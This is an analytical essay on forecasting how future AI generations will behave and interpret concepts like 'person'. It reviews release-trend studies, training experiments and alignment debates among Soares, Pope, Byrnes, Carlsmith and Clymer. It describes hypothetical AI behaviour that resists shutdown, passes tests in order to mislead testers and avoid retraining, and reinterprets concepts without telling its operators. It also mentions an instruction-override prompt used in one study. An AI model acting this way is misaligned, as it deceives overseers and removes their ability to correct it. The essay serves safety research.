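*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) comes closest to a true forecast. Parikh asked 45 models about 20 choices with two defensible options, such as what to name a cat, and posed each choice both as a neutral question and as a statement ending in "right?". The "right?" wording slightly raised agreement in older models but lowered it in newer ones. The effect went from +4 to −28 percentage points in GPT models, +7 to −32 in Claude models and +16 to −11 in Qwen models. Two models released during the study fit the trend.

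Two releases are a very small test, but they suggest that some behaviour changes steadily enough to forecast. It is less clear what the trend measures. When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by 19.6 points on average. Newer models may have become more resistant to users who sound sure, or only to one familiar way of seeking agreement.

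A similar trend appears in longer conversations. In Parikh's *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), users insist on a false sum, beg for a backdated doctor's note or seek praise for a reckless plan. Across 60 models, those that scored higher on a capability index tended to give in less often, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.69. Parikh registered a prediction that the trend would hold in six new scenes before running them, and it did. This tested the forecast on new situations but not on new models. How the models held their position depended more on the developer. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feeling and offer an alternative, while Google's more often cited their own rules.

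Trends like these can also stop without warning. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how often models give the same stock answer when asked to pick a word, a tree or a tool. Across six developers, later releases tended to give more common answers, with a weak but detectable correlation of −0.27 between release order and how unusual the answers were. The fifth generation of Claude then moved back toward less common answers, so extending the earlier trend to those models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

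### Experiments that change the training

Comparing model releases can't show why behaviour changed, because developers change the data, model size and training methods together. Controlled experiments can vary one of these at a time.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly give different answers. They trained three small models on mixtures in which between 0% and 100% of the sample answers came from one group. They then measured how far each model sided with that group:

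agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2).

A score of 0.5 means that the model favours neither side. If 70% of the sample answers came from Democrats and the model scored 0.9 for agreement with Democrats, training would have amplified the imbalance by 0.2. Every training method tested amplified the imbalance, though much less when the models reasoned before answering. The leaning also spread, less strongly, to questions that the training had not covered. A developer who teaches a model how to judge some cases of "harm" may therefore also change how it judges others.

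Whether a model kept an existing leaning after further training depended on the training method. When the second round used further sample answers, an evenly balanced set was roughly enough to remove the leaning. When it used pairs of better and worse answers, a balanced set left the model close to where it started, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. Some training sequences that rewarded the model's own attempts never restored the balance. A forecaster outside the company usually doesn't know which methods the next model will be trained with, or in what order.

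Two models can also give the same answers to ordinary questions but respond very differently to pressure. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B that ended up neutral after two stages of training. When a prompt told them to disregard earlier instructions and give the other group's answer, versions that had been neutral throughout switched in 58% of cases. Versions that had once leaned Republican or Democratic switched in only 7% and 5% of cases, respectively. A study that recorded only their ordinary answers would have missed this difference.

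The leanings also passed to smaller models trained only on the larger model's answers to general-knowledge, language and arithmetic questions. A model that generates training data could therefore affect how its successor interprets "person", even if none of that data is about persons.

### Training on texts about AI conduct

Training data also includes a lot of text about how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects how models behave. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. The models chose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of short scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current AI's goals.

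| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, questions that matched added documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents added about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Documents added about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. Part of the fall from 45% to 9% comes from how closely the documents matched the questions. Each question had on average just over 2,800 documents about AIs behaving well in similar situations. But the model also chose well on questions with no matching documents. After ordinary post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the gap remained, at 34% without the added documents and 9% with them.

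The documents about bad conduct had less clear effects. They made little difference before post-training, but afterwards the model trained on them made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Their models were also too weak for long tasks with tools, and had none of the reasoning training that companies now use.

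OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One version was trained on documents about good conduct, one on documents about bad conduct and one on neither. All three then went through reasoning training in mathematics and coding, without any safety training. On the scenarios of Tice and colleagues, the versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the good-conduct and bad-conduct versions scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On agent tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

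OpenAI suggests that any text about AI misconduct may make such misconduct more prominent to a model, however the story ends. It also lists reasons for caution, including that its 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. That is possible, though Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from about 500 million tokens added late in training. The reasoning training, the larger model and the different tests could each also explain the weaker result.

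The effect faded quickly as the tests moved away from the training documents. This matters for forecasting because two generations trained on different texts about AI might answer written scenarios differently but treat a server full of copied persons in much the same way. Comparing only their answers would exaggerate the change.

### The case for persistence

Most of the evidence so far suggests that models' behaviour changes a good deal between releases. Companies publish documents that set out how their models should behave, and present them as provisional. OpenAI describes its own as written for the next three months at most. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that much of the behaviour will nevertheless last. It gives four reasons for expecting these documents to still have a large influence on much more powerful models.

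| Source of persistence | How it works | Limit that Forethought accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Later models learn from earlier models' answers, and from what people write about those models | Developers can probably train away a narrow behaviour that they notice |
| Institutions | A rewrite needs agreement from many teams, and could bring unknown problems, while those of the old version are mostly known | AI systems might make rewriting easier |
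| Users and software developers | People dislike change, and their software relies on what a model will refuse | Applies only to uses that already exist |
| Public norms | If people expect AI to be impartial, a company that drops impartiality will face protest | May weaken if more companies build models and their behaviour varies more |

Forethought thinks institutional habit would matter most if AI systems began improving each other within weeks. The people in charge would be making urgent decisions under stress, and reusing the last model's document would seem safest. Rules written for a system with modest abilities could then govern a far more capable one.

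Most of this argument concerns the written rule and familiar behaviour. A company could keep "do not end a person's life" in its document through ten generations while later models interpreted "person" differently. Users and public opinion would not prevent this change either, because hardly anybody relies on how a model treats copied minds. Forethought itself says that behaviour is not yet settled where a new use has no established practice.

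Training data could be different. Forethought expects abstract attitudes to be harder to change between generations than specific, visible behaviours. If that is right, a way of resolving a broken concept might persist because it is abstract and nobody notices it well enough to train it away. This is a reasonable guess, but none of the comparisons above tests it.

### How to run a proper back-test

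No published study has recorded forecasts of how a new model would interpret hard cases and then scored those forecasts, though doing so would not be difficult. This section calls the current model generation N and the next release N+1.

1. Write cases in which a concept splits, including follow-up cases that separate the six resolutions. Keep half of them private, and turn some into tasks with tools.
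2. Test generation N on every case, with several wordings and repeated runs.
3. Before N+1 comes out, record a forecast for each case, such as "N+1 will permit the deletion in 30% of runs". Fix the scoring rules at the same time.
4. Test N+1 on the same cases with the same prompts, and test N again alongside it.
5. Compare the forecasts with simple alternatives that need no theory of how models interpret anything.

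The most important alternative for comparison is a forecast of no change, which copies N's results. If most cases are easy, it will be nearly perfect, and a more sophisticated forecast will score well for the same reason. Two other alternatives are the developer's average over its earlier models and an average over all developers, which did best on the scores of Fan and colleagues. The average over all developers may also become harder to beat. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the answers of 32 models to 10,000 prompts and found that each family forms its own cluster, but that the distances between families shrink over time.

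A simple score for a forecast is

skill = 1 − (its average error / the average error of the no-change forecast).

If the no-change forecast misses by 12 percentage points on average and the researcher's forecast misses by 9, the researcher's forecast has a skill score of 0.25. A score of zero means the researcher's work on interpretation added nothing, and a negative score means it made the forecast worse.

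Retesting N matters because a developer can change a model without changing its name. Huang found such a change and also measured how much answers vary without one. Claude models repeated 97.5% to 98.8% of their answers when given identical prompts two to four weeks apart, while a GPT model repeated only 85.6% after a few days. A change in one answer in seven would therefore be unusual for the Claude models but not for the GPT model.

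Comparisons between generations also need exactly matched cases. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), which scores how models support people emotionally, describes an early draft in which Claude Opus 4.7 seemed worse than Opus 4.6 at holding back unwanted advice. The two models had only four scenarios in common, and on properly matched scenarios the newer model was better. Averages can also hide changes. GPT-5's overall score fell by only 0.32 points, while its score for holding back advice fell by 2.44. A forecaster should therefore predict each case separately and score hard and easy cases separately.

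Each release counts as one trial, however many cases it includes, because a single change in training can shift all of them together. Suppose a method beats the no-change forecast in 9 of 12 releases. A method with no skill would do at least that well about 7% of the time, so even a dozen releases would leave some doubt. Researchers could get more trials by going back to old open models, which remain available in fixed versions. But the forecaster would have to work without knowing how the later models behave, and anyone who follows the field already has some idea. Forecasts two or three releases ahead would also be worth recording, to see how quickly the errors grow.

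People directed the training of every generation in these comparisons, and the same will be true of most models available for a back-test in the near future. Researchers could partly allow for this by recording how much of each model's training data and grading came from earlier models, then checking whether forecasts get worse as that share rises. But companies rarely publish that share, and even where it is high, people have so far chosen what to delegate to models and what to check. If Lucas's objection applies, a method could predict every one of these releases correctly and still fail on the first generation for which AI systems make those choices.

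## Arguments about whether greater capability breaks the inference

A back-test can cover only models that already exist. For now, claims about later generations have to rest on arguments about how training works and how intelligence develops. Most of these arguments concern alignment, meaning whether a system pursues what its makers intended, and few mention concepts whose interpretations diverge. They still bear on the last of the forecast's four steps, from today's models to their successors.

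### Soares's argument for a break

Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's skills start to work far beyond its training but its good conduct does not.

1. At some point a system will perform well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology.
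2. Training pulls systems towards good reasoning, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately.
3. Nothing pulls systems as strongly towards the goals their makers intended.
4. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to override restraints such as a trained willingness to accept shutdown.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who spread their genes, but those ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When people became able to understand genetic fitness, they did not start pursuing it and instead invented condoms.

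Pope (2023) disputes the analogy between human evolution and AI training in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, and that nearly all of this learning was lost at death until culture could pass some on. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope argues that this explains the sudden rise in human abilities, and that AI developers have no comparable amount of lost learning to start preserving. He also denies that humans were trained in one environment and then used in another. Each person learns afresh, so ancient and modern people are more like the products of separate training runs. Clymer (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, adds that most people still want children, and usually their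 own.

These replies remove much of the evidence for a sudden jump, but they do not refute the third premise. A break in interpretation requires little more than the second and third premises. A successor with a wrong world model will make wrong predictions, which training can correct, so it should learn that a copied person's conscious process and memories can be separated. If it then decides that only the memories matter, that judgment will not make any of its predictions wrong. The break could also happen gradually, and in a system that does not resist shutdown.

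One could test the third premise by teaching models of increasing strength to resolve several split concepts in the same way, then trying them on concepts left out of the training. If stronger models generalised the taught resolution as widely as they generalised new skills, the premise would look doubtful. This result would probably not persuade Soares, who expects models to keep improving on measures of alignment before the turn and says in advance that good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way. *Sharp Left Turn* likewise stresses that the claim is about a mechanism rather than trends so far.

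Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could reaching certain levels of capability without a turn, but he doesn't specify which levels. He also admits that, inconveniently, most of the advance warning he expects has already arrived. This makes his argument hard to use as a forecast, though it could still be right.

### Abilities that researchers cannot study yet

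In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But he thinks Pope's account of human progress leaves out people's ability to generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and keep building on them without limit. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data.

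When he wrote, Byrnes thought that public models did not do all this to any significant degree, partly because they did not permanently learn from what they worked out in a conversation. That may be partly out of date now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, though a model can lead a research task without permanently learning from it.

The argument for a break is that a system that keeps learning will discover options and ideas its makers never considered, and that these will change its concepts. Nobody can observe how the ability to keep learning affects a system's values until a system has it. Tests of systems without this ability therefore leave out the process most likely to change how a system interprets "person". This argument is a version of the extrapolator's circle.

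Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with Ev, a fictional designer who built humans 100,000 years ago to spread their genes. Suppose people have since replaced their DNA with XNA, an artificial molecule that cannot develop cancer. Whether Ev has succeeded depends on whether she wanted people to pass on DNA in particular or any molecule that does the same job. She may never have thought about it, and her original intention doesn't settle the question. A perfectly obedient successor would have the same trouble with "do not end a person's life", because its makers may have had no intention about copies for it to obey.

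An obvious reply is that people can stay involved at every step and clarify what they want as discoveries come in, which is how most people use models today. Byrnes does not find this very reassuring. When a concept splits, people can clarify what they want only if the system reports the split. If a successor starts to distinguish two kinds of person without telling its operators, they will not know there is anything to clarify.

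Researchers could already test on a small scale whether lasting learning changes how a model interprets human concepts. They could let a model work on a research problem for several weeks with a memory it can revise, and test its interpretations at the start, middle and end. If its knowledge grew a great deal while its interpretations stayed the same, there would be less reason to fear that lasting learning changes them.

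### When the system can distort the evidence

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith separates two easily confused problems. The first is generalisation from safe inputs to dangerous ones. Developers can test a system only where a bad choice does limited harm, but they need to know what it will do when it has a real chance to take control. The second is that the system may behave well in tests to mislead the testers, which would distort their evidence about dangerous inputs.

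Carlsmith thinks some cases of generalisation are fairly easy if there is no deliberate distortion. Suppose an AI system could press a button for extra computing power in every task, and its developers have trained it not to. The system has never dealt with a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. The developers can leave fans of three other teams out of training and test whether the system still leaves the button alone when it first meets each group. If it does, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

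The same design would work for interpretation. Researchers could train a model to consult its operator whenever a concept splits, using examples such as "death" and ventilators. They could then test it on concepts held back from training, such as "mother", which split when egg donation allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth. If the model consulted its operator on every held-back concept at the first attempt, we could reasonably expect it to do so for another split of this kind. Carlsmith accepts that moving to dangerous inputs may differ from every change that researchers can safely study. Similarly, a split that only a successor can detect may differ from every split that researchers can study, even when nothing dangerous is involved.

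Distorted evidence is harder to deal with because more tests may not help. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a successor would delete the copied person when it mattered, and that it passes 100 tests in a row. Assume that a successor that would not delete the copy always passes. If one that would delete it fails 5% of tests, independently each time, the chance that this successor would delete the copy drops from 20% to about 0.15%. If the failure rate is instead one test in a thousand, the chance drops only to about 18%. Greater capability would probably reduce the failure rate, so the same record would be weaker evidence about a successor than about a current model.

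This argument assumes that the system knows what its testers expect, that it interprets the concept differently, and that it has a reason to hide the difference. Current models often do know what their testers expect. The last assumption is the most doubtful in studies of interpretation, since a system gains little by hiding how it understands "tolm". But it could have a reason to hide how it would treat persons if an honest answer would lead to retraining. A milder form of the problem can arise without any plan to deceive, because training can reward the expected written answer without affecting what the system does on a server.

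Carlsmith describes several ways to look for hidden motives. Researchers can make a system believe that a dangerous option is real, add noise to its internal activity, or change its incentives so that it benefits from revealing its motives. He doubts that the first method would fool a system smarter than its testers. If all these methods kept matching the results of ordinary tests in increasingly capable models, there would be less reason to think that hidden motives distort those results.

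Carlsmith also distinguishes new options from new capabilities. It is easier to predict whether a kind and honest person would rob you if given the chance than what that person would do after also taking a drug that greatly increased their intelligence. He therefore wants developers to increase a system's capabilities while it has only safe options, then test it again before allowing it any others. Developers then wouldn't have to forecast a distant successor's behaviour from today's models, but they would have to judge the stronger system's behaviour accurately, which is difficult if it reasons with concepts that people don't have.

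### New problems that resemble old ones

Besides criticizing the evolutionary analogy, Pope argues that past advances in capability left alignment techniques mostly intact, that future advances will be similar in kind, and that the techniques will therefore keep working. He pairs each of eight alignment techniques with each of eleven recent advances and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs. For example, he expects training on human ratings to work about as well after developers change how they balance a model's size against the amount of training data. He thinks ordinary engineering can fix the smaller problems.

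Pope proposes picking one technique and one capability advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective. This is a good test, but a technique can remain effective while the interpretation it produces changes. For example, training with a written constitution can work equally well with two different judging models but produce a different interpretation of "harm" with each.

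Pope also concedes that it is riskier for AI systems to keep refining their own training data, because the feedback could carry them away from human values. A model gets its values much more from its data than from its architecture, and the long-run effects of training models on earlier models' output are hard to predict. This concession matters more for successors than for the systems Pope mainly discusses, because earlier AI systems train successors. His argument for continuity is therefore weakest for successors, the systems this forecast is about.

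He still thinks the risk is manageable, since training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations. But with a split concept, the dispute is over which situations count as similar. Deleting a copied person resembles deleting a duplicate file in some respects and killing someone in others, and the training examples may not determine which resemblance the model follows.

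Pope's test could apply to this case if the "advance" were a switch to AI-written training data and the "technique" were teaching a model to interpret a term in a particular way. If the switch greatly changed that interpretation, the result would count against his argument.

### Whether small steps add up

Clymer defends continuity by arguing that no generation has to align a system far more capable than itself. People align a system only slightly more capable than they are, that system aligns a slightly more capable one, and so on. In one version, developers start with AI systems that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take an expert 12 months. They then ask those systems to build one that can be trusted with 24-month tasks.

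The weaker systems need some way to grade the stronger one. Clymer suggests that many of them could judge one answer together, or that they could collect old forecasting questions and withhold the known outcomes from the stronger system. Those outcomes show which forecasts were correct, but the case of the copied person has no similar source of correct answers.

Clymer anticipates the objection that he has just divided one huge change into many small ones. He answers that no huge change remains, because the effort available for checking grows along with the systems that need it. That may be true of checking whether work is correct. But in checking interpretation, extra effort mostly helps the overseers detect departures from their own interpretation. A thousand copies of the previous model will all approve a successor that interprets "person" as they do, even if their interpretation has already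 moved away from what people meant.

Whether small reinterpretations accumulate depends on how they occur and on what corrects them. Suppose each generation reverses its predecessor's verdict on 2% of hard cases, and the cases vary at random. After n generations, the share of verdicts that match the first generation's is

(1 + 0.96ⁿ) / 2.

The table compares this with two other possibilities. In one, every reversal goes from "forbidden" to "allowed", and the figures cover only cases that the first generation forbade. In the other, reversals are random, but an outside check corrects a fifth of the accumulated departures in each generation.

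| Generations | Random reversals | Reversals in one direction | Random reversals with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | 94% |
| 20 | 72% | 67% | 93% |
| 50 | 56% | 36% | 93% |

In all three, each generation agrees with the previous one about as often as in the first row, except on the verdicts that the check restores. A developer who compared each release only with its predecessor would see about 98% agreement each time and might never notice a problem.

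Correction can make small changes between generations safe if the standard for correction comes from outside the chain of AI systems. People can supply that standard for cases they can judge, such as the service dog in the restaurant. For distinctions that only the AI systems draw, the previous generation may be the only judge, and its corrections would at most return successors to its own interpretation. Some departures from the first generation's interpretation might also be improvements, and a fixed standard would wrongly reverse them.

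A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* fairly objects to pessimists that a new failure could appear anywhere in a continuous process without being likely at each step. If ten comparable steps had gone well and we knew nothing else, a standard rule would put the chance of failure at the next step at 1 in 12. But the rule assumes that the steps are alike, and the first step in which AI systems choose the training data may differ from the earlier ones. Comparisons of past releases can't settle whether it will, but they showed enough change between generations to make the accumulation of such changes a realistic worry.

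Researchers could test the small-steps argument directly by extending the experiment in which one model trains another. They could run about 20 rounds and compare each round with both the first and the previous one. Clymer's argument would be weaker if each step looked harmless but the models' interpretations ended up far from those in the first round. If the interpretations stayed close to the first round's without human correction, there would be much less reason to worry about accumulated changes.

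### Methods that outlast their findings

Even if no current finding applies to successors, the research might still be useful because its methods and questions apply to them. A researcher could give the case of the copied person to any system that accepts text, whatever its architecture. Carlsmith imagines a broad summary of an AI's behaviour on all the inputs that researchers can safely test, which they could produce again after every change in training. Automated researchers could make this work much cheaper.

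The argument assumes that the tests will keep measuring the same thing and that people will be able to judge the results. Both assumptions could fail. A question that shows how a current model interprets "person" might show only what a successor has learned from the literature on copied persons. Pope accepts that methods that depend on a model's internal structure are a major exception to his optimism, because different architectures need different tools.

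Suppose a set of written cases predicts what today's agents do with the copies on a simulated server, but not what agents with a new architecture do. That would count against carrying over the method, even if the new agents gave the same written answers. The argument also doesn't predict how a successor will interpret anything. It supports the more modest aim of keeping good tests ready for when a successor exists.

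### Knowing how people would extend a concept

Greater capability should make a system better at predicting how people would extend a concept. Byrnes reports a similar, optimistic argument from Pope and Beren Millidge that learning what people want is usually easier than learning how to bring it about. For example, Byrnes does not know how to make a super-plague, but he knows that he opposes one. An AI system could likewise learn human preferences about things far beyond its own abilities.

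Soares doubts that capable systems will act on what they know about human values, though he does not dispute that they will know a great deal. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that more intelligent chimpanzees would be more willing to give up their hunger drive for genetic fitness. Pope replies that Soares has missed his point, which is that human values are easy for a model both to learn and to connect to its decisions.

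*Success without dignity* (2023) suggests how both could be partly right. Pre-training might give a model both the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for and the concept of fooling the supervisor into thinking it did well. If fooling the supervisor is hard, a fairly small amount of further training could be enough to make the first concept guide the model. In that case, we could learn little about which concept guides the model from what it knows.

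To see how far knowledge alone can take a system, let k be the chance that it correctly predicts how people would extend a concept, g the chance that the prediction guides its action, and b the chance that it acts as people would want for some other reason. It then acts as people would want with probability

g × k + (1 − g) × b.

If g is 0.6 and b is 0.3, raising k from 0.7 to 0.99 raises the result from 0.54 to about 0.71. Further gains in knowledge could raise it only to 0.72. The system would still score almost perfectly on a written test of how well it predicts human judgements.

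Researchers can measure a model's predictions of human judgments separately from whether it acts on them. They could ask a model what a panel of people would decide about the copied person after a day's discussion, then test in separate runs whether it acts on that prediction when it manages the server. If stronger models acted on their predictions more consistently, even when a task gave them reason not to, this would be evidence against Soares's doubt. If the predictions kept improving but the models did not act on them more consistently, this would undermine Pope's position.

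A system could also act safely without being guided by human concepts. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that a system's motives need only together produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. A successor that never made an irreversible deletion without approval would protect both copies, whatever it understood by "person". But such a rule covers only the harms that people foresaw when they wrote it. A rule against irreversible deletion, for example, would not stop a successor from changing a person's character gradually and reversibly.

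### What longer reflection would change

A successor might think about a split concept for the equivalent of years. We would expect systems that reflect longer to agree more about facts, since evidence corrects their mistakes, but they may not agree more about values. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, who holds that there are "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning several sets of goals that a system could settle on and find no reason to change.

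Suppose one successor starts out believing that death is bad because experience stops, and another that it is bad because a person's character and plans are lost. After long reflection, the first still opposes deleting a copy and may accept erasing someone's memories. The second takes the opposite view on both. Neither has contradicted itself, and they agree on all the facts.

Shared training could still lead successors to agree. If they all learned from the same earlier models, they might start from the same belief and reach the same conclusion, whether or not people would accept it.

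Agreement with humans also depends on what humans would conclude. Clymer had a college friend who seemed kind and ethical but said he would kill everyone alive if he could replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Carlsmith points out that new forms of reflection could also change the ethics of people with enhanced intelligence in strange ways. So we can't assume that a human who thought for long enough would reach the answer that people would give today.

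An experiment could give several models and a group of people both a short and a long time to consider the same split concepts, then compare how their interpretations change with more time.

| Result of longer reflection | Differences between models | Differences between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Models converge with humans | Shrink | Shrink |
| Models converge only with one another | Shrink | Stay the same or grow |
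| Models converge with neither | Stay the same or grow | Stay the same or grow |

The reasoning-effort experiment was a small version of this, but its cases left less to think about than split concepts would. The models would need to reason for hours rather than for a few paragraphs, and the people would need time to discuss the cases and hear objections. If the people ended up firmly divided into two camps, successors would have no single human answer to converge on.
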